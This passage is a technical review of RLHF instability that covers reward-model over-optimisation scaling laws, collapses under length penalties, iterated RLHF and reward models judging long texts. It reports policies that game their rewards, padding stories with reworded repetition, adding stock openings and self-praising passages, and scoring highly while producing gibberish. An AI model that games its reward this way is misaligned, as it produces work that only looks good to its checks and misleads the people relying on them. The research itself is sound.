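Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter model.

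They measured distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted the true reward with two formulas:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

Best-of-n samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method, and b sets how soon the true reward starts to fall. In the reinforcement learning formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. With best-of-n, it does so at four times the KL divergence at the peak.

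Larger proxy reward models and more comparison data raised the peak true reward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the true reward as stopping training earlier.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the downturn. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores still raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy score. If the true reward and the noise have equal variances, the true reward rises half as much. The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors are concentrated in the kinds of responses that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*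 (2026) points out that, with an imperfect proxy, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fit about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the true reward rising and then falling than for this exact curve. Adding a length correction to the objective did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which is good evidence that policies exploit more than length.

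Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, observed severe reward collapse. They used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200.

The most recent measurements concern how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

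σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two constraints limit a policy's average reward. A policy that moves K away from the reference model can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). Also, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the policy can't do better on average than picking the best of those. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model can't raise the limit, and the policy risks over-optimising.

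Experiments on how the peak true reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

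Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and an idealised version of the KL-penalised optimum rather than training a policy. Like Gao and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues, they used a reward model instead of people to define the true reward. The rise and fall in true reward is well established for proxies much smaller than the model that defines it, but it is less clear how soon the fall begins when a developer trains against a large modern reward model and people judge the result.

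### Prompts the reward model has not seen

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) report that adding prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF training unstable or even made it collapse, which they attribute to inaccurate rewards. They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO and a 72-billion-parameter reward model. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's own preference data. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where programs can check answers more reliably. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on the AIME 2025 competition dropped by 2%.

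Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, rewards tended to rise because responses got longer. With the largest, response lengths were much more stable, and the policy had its highest style-corrected score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended prompts. They conclude that large reward models are more resilient to unfamiliar responses.

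The smallest reward model needed help to keep training stable:

| Training against the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Step of best checkpoint before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| KL penalty, loss averaged per response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with bounded rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

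For the last row, the scores were standardised within each group and passed through the tanh function, which limits the effect of outliers by turning a score one standard deviation above the mean into 0.76 and a score two above into 0.96. The extra 400 steps raised the ordinary ArenaHard score but lowered the style-corrected one, so a run can stay stable while the policy improves mainly in style.

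Averaging the loss per response also held back growth in length, although Liu, Chen and colleagues blamed this rule for lengthening incorrect answers. The two findings are compatible because, if a reward model favours long responses, these tend to have positive advantages, and dividing by length then reduces how strongly each of their tokens is reinforced.

With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, and leaving them out gave a slightly better ArenaHard score (91.0 against 90.0). That run used a different policy from the runs in the table, so it can't be compared directly with them. The evidence about unfamiliar prompts is weaker than the evidence about reward model size. Wang and colleagues don't define collapse, count the failed runs or report a controlled comparison of familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Their explanation is plausible because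 a reward model's errors are likely to be largest on text unlike its training data, but it rests on the developers' own judgment.

### Collapse under length penalties

In their June 2026 study of reasoning models, Lee and colleagues define a run as collapsed if its average reasoning length falls below a threshold (500 tokens for the MATH-500 test) and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more consecutive steps. The rewards come from checked answers to mathematics problems, not from a preference model, so the study is evidence about GRPO and length penalties rather than about RLHF as a whole.

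Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,200 steps. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. They then varied the weight of a length penalty on wrong answers.

| Weight of the penalty on wrong answers | Final accuracy on MATH-500 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0 (first run) | 84.4% | 2,255 |
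| 0 (second run) | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, even when the penalty's weight was 30 times smaller than that of the bonus for correct answers. One of the two runs without the penalty also collapsed. If each run had a 50% chance of collapsing regardless of the penalty, all three runs with it would collapse one time in eight. A wider comparison is more convincing evidence that the penalty is linked to collapse. All eight methods with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six methods that either adjusted rewards for length only on correct answers or used a simple cut-off.

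Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards within a group. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty, so a penalty weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.3. For a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time, about 3% of groups are entirely wrong. The weight of the brevity bonus likewise has no effect when every answer is correct, as in about 72% of groups for a problem solved 98% of the time. This may be why a run with no penalty on wrong answers also collapsed.

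Other parts of their explanation are flawed. They argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but in their two-response example the advantage always has magnitude 1. Their printed formula for the table's penalties also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which should make wrong answers longer. These problems leave the cause of the collapses unsettled, although the collapses themselves are clear.

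These collapses were not over-optimisation, because the policy ended up with a lower score on the reward it was training to maximise. At 59.6% accuracy, the average reward can't exceed 0.77 even if every correct answer gets the full bonus for brevity, whereas the starting model's accuracy alone contributed 0.89. These figures exclude a separate bonus for correct formatting. The drop suggests a problem with the optimiser. Too high a learning rate can also break a run, as it has with some methods that reward individual tokens.

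### Retraining the reward model and the policy in turn

Many developers repeat RLHF in rounds. They collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This should reduce over-optimisation, because people can label the responses that the last reward model overrated.

Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and true reward narrowed over four rounds of training. When policies restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model in each round, their true reward no longer fell below zero at high KL divergence. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. But when each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this lack of recovery to falling entropy. When a policy's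 responses no longer vary, it has few better ones to learn from.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also make matters worse, a result they call alignment collapse. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, these responses fill the next round's training data, and retraining reinforces the errors instead of correcting them.

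Their analysis treats the policy as moving first and the reward model as responding. A policy that took this response into account would maximise an effective reward with two parts. One is the current score, and the other is a steering term, which estimates how training the reward model on the response would change the scores of the policy's responses. Standard RLHF ignores the steering term. In a simplified form, it is

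−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the reward model's score for the response, U is its true quality and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. If a response scores 5 but is worth only 3, the term is negative, and it is larger if training on the response would change its score a lot. An underrated response gets a bonus.

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO), a proposed fix, adds this term to the policy's reward. Since the true quality is unknown in practice, a "lookahead" version estimates the error from how the reward model's last update changed its scores. If a response's score has just dropped, the method treats the response as still overrated and lowers its reward further.

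The first test of FPO used an artificial problem with ten dimensions and a known optimum. Standard training approached the optimum and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger reward model substantially improved standard training. This limits the claim, because accurate labels should correct overrated responses unless the reward model lacks the capacity to learn from them.

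The language-model test used a policy with 1 billion parameters and a small reward model with only its final layer trainable. Another language model supplied the preferences. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight responses and trained on the one with the highest adjusted score. On 817 questions, excluding ties, FPO won 63.2% of comparisons with standard training when it could consult the model that supplied the preferences, and 54.6% when it used the lookahead estimate. The higher figure partly reflects access to that model. Neither comparison included the starting model, so the results don't show that standard training had collapsed.

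### How often these failures happen in RLHF

None of these studies reports what share of ordinary RLHF runs fail. Published work probably understates that share because, as Verma observes, papers mostly describe the runs that worked.

The evidence is strongest for over-optimisation. Researchers have reproduced it with PPO, best-of-n and DPO, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It seems to be the normal result of optimising long enough against a weak reward model, though most measurements rely on simulated preferences. Several studies of RLHF also report a loss of diversity, and responses commonly grow moderately longer.

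Outright breakdown of an RLHF run is less well documented. Wang and colleagues say it happened "often" with unfamiliar prompts, but they give no count and describe only one developer's experience. The clearest collapses into very short responses come from training on checked answers, usually with a reward for brevity. Alignment collapse has so far appeared only in small artificial problems. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that developers can largely avoid it by restarting from the fine-tuned model and keeping the old comparisons.

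## Reward models and training on texts of thousands of words

The classic experiments on length bias used short answers. Responses in Singhal and colleagues' three datasets averaged 45, 169 and 236 tokens, and none of their policies averaged more than 257 tokens, or about 200 words. A 3,000-word report is about 4,000 tokens. At that length, a reward model has more chances to miss an error, a policy has more room for filler, and the gradients are, in theory, larger.

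Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether training on long texts is less stable. Such a test would train the same policy against the same reward model several times and change only the length of the responses. The available studies test reward models on long responses, compare finished models on requests of different lengths, or describe training projects that changed several things at once. They provide more evidence about judging and writing long texts than about the stability of training.

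### Accuracy on long responses

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the main test of reward models on long responses. It covers open-ended questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The researchers took prompts from existing datasets, collected responses from more than 15 models and dropped any under 200 tokens. In mathematics, the chosen response is the one with the correct solution. For the other subtasks, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the chosen response was better than three rejected ones. A reward model has to rank the chosen response above all three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Mathematics has only one rejected response per prompt, so guessing would succeed 50% of the time there.

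Chosen responses average 3,208 tokens and rejected ones 2,741. Huang and colleagues argue that detail matters in long answers, so the longer response may be the better one. But language models supplied most of the labels, and they may also favour length. A reward model with a length bias could therefore score well on the benchmark, which can't show whether that bias grows as responses get longer.

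The tested models include classifiers, which output only a number, and generative reward models.

| Reward model | Type | Long-form RewardBench | Writing only | Mathematics only | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | Classifier | 74.9% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 74.6% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 76.5% |
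| AllenAI-Llama-70B | Classifier | 74.4% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 73.6% | 72.2% | 90.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | Generative | 60.9% | 56.9% | 73.1% | 64.9% |

Reward models do only slightly worse on long responses in Huang and colleagues' figures, although the paper concludes that they do significantly worse. Across the 22 models in the main results, accuracy averages 1.5 percentage points lower than on RewardBench 2, which mostly uses shorter responses and also mostly asks models to pick the best of four. Seven of the 22 did better on the long responses. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it shows no sign of a steep decline.

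The generative models in the table received all the candidates at once. When they had to score each response separately, GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%. Huang and colleagues explain that these models often gave different responses the same score, which counts as a failure. This is reward concentration in the sense that scores fall in a narrow band. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on short responses, so their results don't show whether long responses cause more ties.

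### Finding one error in a long answer

Huang and colleagues also ran the closest available test of length alone. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made two versions of each answer, inserting a false or harmful statement in one and a similar but true or harmless statement at the same point in the other. The two versions are about equally long, so a length bias has almost no effect on the choice between them.

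The number of insertion points rises by one per 1,000 tokens. The paper's total of 7,200 pairs fits a single error per pair, since 100 prompts, two kinds of error and 36 combinations of length and position (1 + 2 + … + 8) multiply to 7,200. However, the paper's description could also mean that longer answers contain more errors.

This test covered only two reward models, both from 2024. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as answers got longer, and it did worst on errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier was less affected by length but was most accurate when the error came near the end. Training a policy against either model would penalize errors less in the places where that model tends to miss them.

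This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' results on truncated responses, because here the opening indicates which version is better only if it contains the error.

Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on preference pairs sorted into four groups by length. Classifiers did about equally well on the benchmark regardless of the group used for training, while generative models tended to do better after training on longer responses. A classifier trained on short answers may therefore work reasonably well on long ones.

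### Separate rewards for length, format and quality

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to write up to 14,000 tokens at a time. They dropped the KL penalty and used three rewards:

- **Length.** Another language model predicts a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A response within the range earns 1. A shorter one earns its length divided by the lower limit, and a longer one earns less the closer it comes to the maximum length.
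- **Writing quality.** A 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores the text as a whole.
- **Format.** The response must contain a planning section followed by an answer. This reward also penalises repetition, since a policy could otherwise reach its target length with nearly identical paragraphs.

Averaging the raw rewards would let the reward with the largest numbers dominate. Suppose one response scores 6 for writing and 0.5 for length, and another scores 4 and 1. The averages are 3.25 and 2.5, so the first response wins despite being half the required length. Wu, Bai and colleagues were most concerned that length or format would outweigh quality. They normalise each reward within the group of responses to the same prompt, convert it to an advantage, and average the three advantages. In the example, each response gets +1 on one reward and −1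 on the other, so they tie.

The remedy shares the drawback of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the first response had been only 27 words short of a 2,700-word minimum, its normalised length reward would still have been −1, the same as if half the text had been missing.

The published ablations removed other parts of the method. Arena-Write, in the table, is a set of 100 writing requests. A model's Elo rating on it is based on how often a judge prefers its responses to those of other models.

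| | WritingBench (out of 10) | Arena-Write Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.69 | 1,447 |
| Without extra pretraining on books and reports | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Without extra pretraining or planning | 8.04 | 668 |

Planning before writing made a large difference on Arena-Write. But Wu, Bai and colleagues report no run that left out one of the three rewards or averaged them without normalising, so it is unknown how much each reward or the normalisation contributed.

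They describe how the policy exploited the rewards. It padded texts with slightly reworded repetitions to reach the required length, used stock openings such as "Early morning", and added unnecessary sophisticated-sounding words. The repetition penalty reduced these behaviors but did not eliminate them.

### Quality at different lengths

LongWriter-Zero did much worse in an independent test. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words, using 30 prompts in each of six length ranges. GPT-5.4 judged the stories on a rubric that runs from −159 to 108. LongWriter-Zero averaged −27.1, the lowest of any released model they tested, and its stories were very repetitive.

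Its stories were also 2.21 times as long as requested on average. The ratio was 3.52 for requests of 2,000 to 3,000 words and 1.03 for requests of 8,000 to 12,000. Based on the midpoint of each range, the model wrote roughly 9,000 to 10,000 words whenever the request was for more than 2,000. It matched the longest requests because it wrote about that much regardless of the requested length. The length reward had not taught it to follow length instructions on these prompts, although stories are only part of what it was trained to write.

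| | Quality, 1,000–2,000 words | Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | Actual/requested length, shortest range | Actual/requested length, longest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written stories | 66.4 | 71.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.0 | 47.1 | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 | −11.8 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after GRPO | 58.2 | 37.7 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
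| LongWriter-Zero | 10.4 | −41.2 | 2.55 | 1.03 |

Each length range has its own prompts, so length isn't the only thing that changes. But the human-written stories for the same prompts scored slightly higher in the longest range, so the judge is unlikely to be penalizing stories just for being long. The decline in the models' scores probably reflects worse writing.

Reinforcement learning did not cause the decline in Qwen3.5-9B. Before Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model, its quality fell by 52.7 points between the shortest and longest ranges. After training, it fell by 20.5 points, even though they trained only on stories of up to 4,000 words. Some of the improvement may come from writing less, since a shorter story is easier to keep coherent. In the longest range, the trained model wrote 70% of the requested length, compared with 88% before training. Gemma's quality held up well,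 but it wrote about a third of the requested length.

Rajendhran and colleagues also found a length bias that favored short stories, the reverse of the classic bias. Their training reward came from Gemini 3 Flash, which deducted points for faults such as clichés and contradictions. Shorter stories could earn inflated scores because they had fewer sentences to fault. To counter this, they multiplied the reward by the square root of the ratio of actual to target length, with a minimum of 0.15, so a story a quarter of the target length keeps half its reward. They chose this mild correction because a dominant length penalty "often destabilized training", though they don't say how often.

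They also worried that the scores of a policy's own stories would become too similar for GRPO to learn from, so they added a human-written story, which usually scored higher, to each group. In the longest range, this model scored 44.1, compared with 37.7 for GRPO without human stories. They trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of the gap.

### Written judgements in place of a bare score

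A single score may be a poor way to judge a story, because its plot, characters and style can differ in quality. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a generative reward model that writes a comparison of two stories on coherence, originality, emotional engagement and fit with the outline, then picks the better one. They first trained it on about 1,400 comparisons in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning had led to the same choice that professional screenwriters made. They then used GRPO to reward correct choices on other pairs.

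The 32-billion-parameter version agreed with screenwriters' judgments on 68.3% of 500 pairs. A Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size agreed on 54.1%, barely better than chance, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 62.0%. Li and colleagues don't report how often screenwriters agree with one another, so it is hard to say how close 68.3% is to the highest achievable rate.

The policy still learns from one number per story, not from the written analysis, but a better judge produces that number. For each prompt, the method picks one of the policy's stories at random and compares the others with it. A story gets a reward of +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. In a test that changed only the reward model, people preferred stories from the policy trained with written judgements 62.7% of the time.

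The paper gives training curves for the reward model but not for the policy that writes the stories. The 32-billion-parameter reward model's average reward rose to about 1.0, while smaller versions levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5 and fluctuated more. If the reward was simply +1 for a correct judgement and −1 for a wrong one, an average near 1.0 means that almost every training judgement was correct, far above the 68.3% on the screenwriters' pairs. The training data included pairs on which several language models had agreed, and these were probably easier. The reward model's outputs, which were critiques rather than stories, also shrank from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500. Li and colleagues nevertheless take this as a sign that good storytelling doesn't need verbosity.

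Li and colleagues' evidence on instability is weak. Their method gives extra weight to high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers, and less to high-confidence correct answers. A version with equal weights had more variable rewards and "occasional instabilities", which they neither define nor count. Their training stories were at most 2,000 characters long, so the experiment provides little evidence about texts of thousands of words.

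Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a clearer breakdown in *Writing-Zero*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, without supervised fine-tuning, against a reward model that gives only a score. Early in training, some responses turned into gibberish. The resulting model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, higher than any other model they tested. This result also casts doubt on LongWriter-Zero's high score on that benchmark. The model's responses were 45% longer than those of a model trained with written comparisons, and passages justifying or praising its own work made up about three fifths of the difference.

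The bare-score reward model was more accurate than the other on both of Jia and colleagues' writing tests, so low accuracy doesn't explain the breakdown. The two runs also used different training algorithms, which could have affected the result. When both methods started from a fine-tuned model instead, the gap nearly disappeared. Human judges called 120 of 166 comparisons ties, preferred the model trained with written comparisons in 28, and the other in 18.

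## Whether one score per response causes the instability

Chen and colleagues call the instability of RLHF structural. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model gives each response one score, which affects the advantage of every token.
2. When the value model is poor, the score outweighs its predictions, so most tokens in a response have advantages with the same sign.
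3. The advantages of early tokens are noisier than those of later ones.
4. The gradient from a response grows with the number of tokens in it.
5. Training is therefore unstable, and a few tokens or patterns with a large influence on the reward model can dominate it.

The first premise simply describes ordinary RLHF. The others hold only under certain assumptions about the value model and the loss.

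### Tokens with the same sign

Chen and colleagues write the advantage of token t in a response of T tokens as

A_t ≈ γ^(T−t) · R − V(s_t),

where R is the score, V(s_t) is the value model's prediction from the text before the token, and γ is a discount for time, which RLHF usually sets to 1. If the predictions are much smaller than the score, the score decides the sign. With a score of 2 and predictions between −0.3 and 0.4, every advantage lies between 1.6 and 2.3. The update then pushes up every token, including those in a false sentence.

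An accurate value model can separate good passages from bad ones. Suppose a response begins well, makes a serious error in its second sentence and then partly recovers. The value model predicts 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4 before the four sentences, and the final score is 0.6. Subtracting each prediction from the final score gives advantages of 0.1, −0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, so the update makes only the sentence with the error less likely.

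With right-or-wrong rewards, even a perfect value model doesn't change the signs in this formula. Its predictions lie between 0 and 1, so every token in a correct response has a positive advantage and every token in an incorrect one a negative advantage. GRPO gives all of a response's tokens the same advantage. Many such runs stay stable, so a shared sign is not enough to cause instability.

The formula also leaves out generalised advantage estimation, for which Chen and colleagues list λ = 0.95. With this value, an early token's advantage depends mostly on how much the value model's predictions rise or fall over roughly the next 20 tokens. The premise therefore fits GRPO, or PPO with λ = 1, better than it fits the settings they list.

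Their own remedy multiplies the response's advantage by a non-negative weight for each token, so training still pushes the probabilities of all the tokens in the same direction. If the remedy makes training more stable, it does so without changing the sign of the advantage.

### Noise in early tokens

The variance of the advantage in Chen and colleagues' formula is

Var(A_t) = γ^(2(T−t)) · Var(R) + Var(V) − 2γ^(T−t) · Cov(R, V).

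They drop Var(V), which can't be negative, to get a lower bound, and infer from it that early tokens have substantially noisier advantages. The reward term doesn't support that inference. If γ is 1, the term equals Var(R) for every token. If γ is 0.999, it is 0.135 Var(R) for a token 1,000 places before the end, so it is smaller for early tokens.

The claim can still be true because of the value model. Suppose the value model always predicts the exact expected score given the text so far, and γ is 1. The covariance then equals Var(V), which leaves

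Var(A_t) = Var(R) − Var(V).

The value model can't predict the score well after only a few words, so Var(V) is small early in a response and large near the end. If the predictions account for 10% of the variance in scores early on and 90% later, the early advantages have nine times the variance of the later ones. But with a good value model, the variance of the advantages never exceeds that of the score, however long the response is. A poor value model makes the early advantages noisier.

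Splitting the score among sentences doesn't by itself remove this noise. In Chen and colleagues' formula for a split reward, a token's advantage includes all the rewards from that token onwards, so the first token's advantage still includes the whole score.

### Gradients that grow with length

A response's gradient is the sum of A_t · g_t over its tokens, where A_t is the token's advantage and g_t is the gradient of its log-probability. Given the preceding text, g_t averages to zero over the policy's possible next tokens. If every token has the same fixed advantage, the cross terms between tokens therefore also average to zero, so the expected squared size of the sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Going from 100 tokens to 4,000 multiplies the squared size by 40 and the size by about 6.3.

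In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to one mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how far each response's gradient was from the average, using part of the last layer. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to response length. This is the best-supported premise of the structural argument.

The loss determines whether long responses then dominate the update. If the algorithm divides each response's gradient by the response's length T, as GRPO does, the gradient's squared size is proportional to 1/T, so longer responses contribute smaller gradients. For a group with one response of 100 tokens and one of 4,000, He and colleagues' formulas imply that noise relative to the average gradient is 3.2 times as high under Dr. GRPO as under GRPO, even though both use one score per response.

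These formulas assume that short and long responses have the same expected gradient. He et al. need the same assumption to call their weighting, which also favours short responses, unbiased. The assumption can fail because successful responses may be systematically shorter or longer than the rest, as Schwab's analysis of length division shows.

Larger gradients don't necessarily make responses longer, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards encourages longer responses only when correct responses are longer on average than incorrect ones. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the update sums over tokens without dividing by length, the net push toward longer responses is proportional to the difference between the two average lengths. Dividing by length adds the separate distortion that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified.

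Length can also cause noise unrelated to the number of scores per response. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) keeps one score per response and attributes the high variance of the exact gradient to the probabilities of whole responses. When the policy has changed since it generated a response, the exact correction is the product of the probability ratios of all the tokens. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a factor of about 21,000, and a ratio of 0.99 gives about 0.00004.

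### A noisy gradient can still be right on average

Suppose a response has n sentences, each of which is good with probability one half, and its score is the number of good sentences. The true gradient of the expected score with respect to the log odds that the first sentence is good is 0.25. The single-score method estimates this gradient by subtracting the expected score from the actual score and multiplying the difference by 0.5 if the first sentence is good or −0.5 if it is bad.

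The estimate averages exactly 0.25 for any number of sentences, n. Its standard deviation is √(n − 1)/4, which is 1.0 for 17 sentences, or four times the gradient. Averaging over 16 responses reduces the standard deviation to the size of the gradient. A separate score for each sentence would give 0.25 every time.

In this example, using one score slows learning but doesn't steer it towards worse responses. Noise can still break a run if the learning rate is too high, so updates that are correct on average only partly protect against instability. *BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair programs, estimates that if only 20 of the 100 tokens in a code patch are edits, allocating credit perfectly would cut the gradient's variance by a factor of five. An imperfect allocation can reduce the noise but also point the update in the wrong direction.

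*Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao et al., 2026) goes further and describes the rewards of other paragraphs as interference. This is fair for the rewards of earlier paragraphs. A later paragraph can't affect them, so they only add noise, which averages out. But a paragraph can affect the rewards of the paragraphs after it. If an introduction promises five arguments and the report delivers two, the introduction lowers the ending's reward. Crediting each paragraph only with its own reward removes noise, but it also hides such effects.

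Theory suggests that a single total score per response contains most of the information needed for learning. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) assume that the true reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps and that the data cover the steps a good policy would take. A learner can then estimate the step rewards by fitting their sum to the total score. They prove that learning from total scores is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps, and they extend the result to Bradley–Terry preferences. They conclude that any gap in practice between the two probably comes from the algorithms.

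Polynomial factors can be large for long texts. The error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 3/2, so guaranteeing the same error with 40 times as many steps takes 64,000 times as many responses. This is an upper bound, and far fewer responses may be enough. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds the two kinds of feedback almost equivalent under a coverage condition, but constructs a problem in which learning from totals alone takes exponentially more attempts.

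### Cases that separate the causes

Ordinary RLHF combines a learned reward model, a reinforcement learning algorithm and a single score per response. Each case in the table removes or changes one of the three.

| Case | What it removes | Faults observed | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-only reward | Learned reward model | Length growth | Reward-model errors as a necessary cause of growth |
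| DPO | Separate reward model, advantages and value model | Length growth, over-optimisation, gradients concentrated on a few tokens | Reinforcement learning as a necessary cause of these |
| PPO with checked answers | Learned preferences | Training collapse | Errors in learned preferences as a necessary cause of collapse |
| Biased reward split among tokens | Single score at the end | Length growth, high rewards on word fragments | The single score as a necessary cause of either |

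In Singhal and colleagues' length-only experiment, responses grew longer because the reward favored longer responses up to a target length. Better credit assignment would not have prevented this, because each extra token below the target brings the response closer to it by the same amount. DPO is less informative about whether the single score causes the instability, because its preference labels also apply to whole responses.

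The strongest evidence about collapse comes from training on problems whose answers can be checked. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model with PPO on competition mathematics, and both its response length and its accuracy soon fell. The checker scored only the final answer and was unlikely to favor short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantage estimates.

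Yuan and colleagues had started their value model from a reward model, as is common. A reward model is trained to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The value predictions therefore rose as the response progressed, whether or not it was going well, and each rise counted as a positive advantage. If predictions rise by 0.01 per token, then with λ = 0.95 an early token's advantage is too high by about 0.2. Tokens near the end gain less because fewer rises follow them. Yuan and colleagues argue that this made the policy favour early tokens and stop sooner.

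With λ = 0.95, the final score also had almost no effect on the value model's targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues pretrained the value model on responses from a fixed policy and used λ = 1 for its targets, but still gave each response only one score. Accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 49.0%.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) changed the algorithm one part at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached nearly full reward.

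- With PPO and λ = 1, the reward rose and then collapsed.
- Limiting the change in each token's probability, instead of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, made training stable.
- Lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again.
- Keeping the value model's predictions between 0 and 1, the range of possible rewards, restored stability even at λ = 0.99.

The reward was the same throughout, so these collapses depended on the optimiser. In a larger experiment, the finished method trained successfully on responses of up to 24,000 tokens with one score each.

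Collapse can happen without any reward signal. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on problems the policy never solved, every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty affected the updates. The shortest responses in each batch became extremely short.

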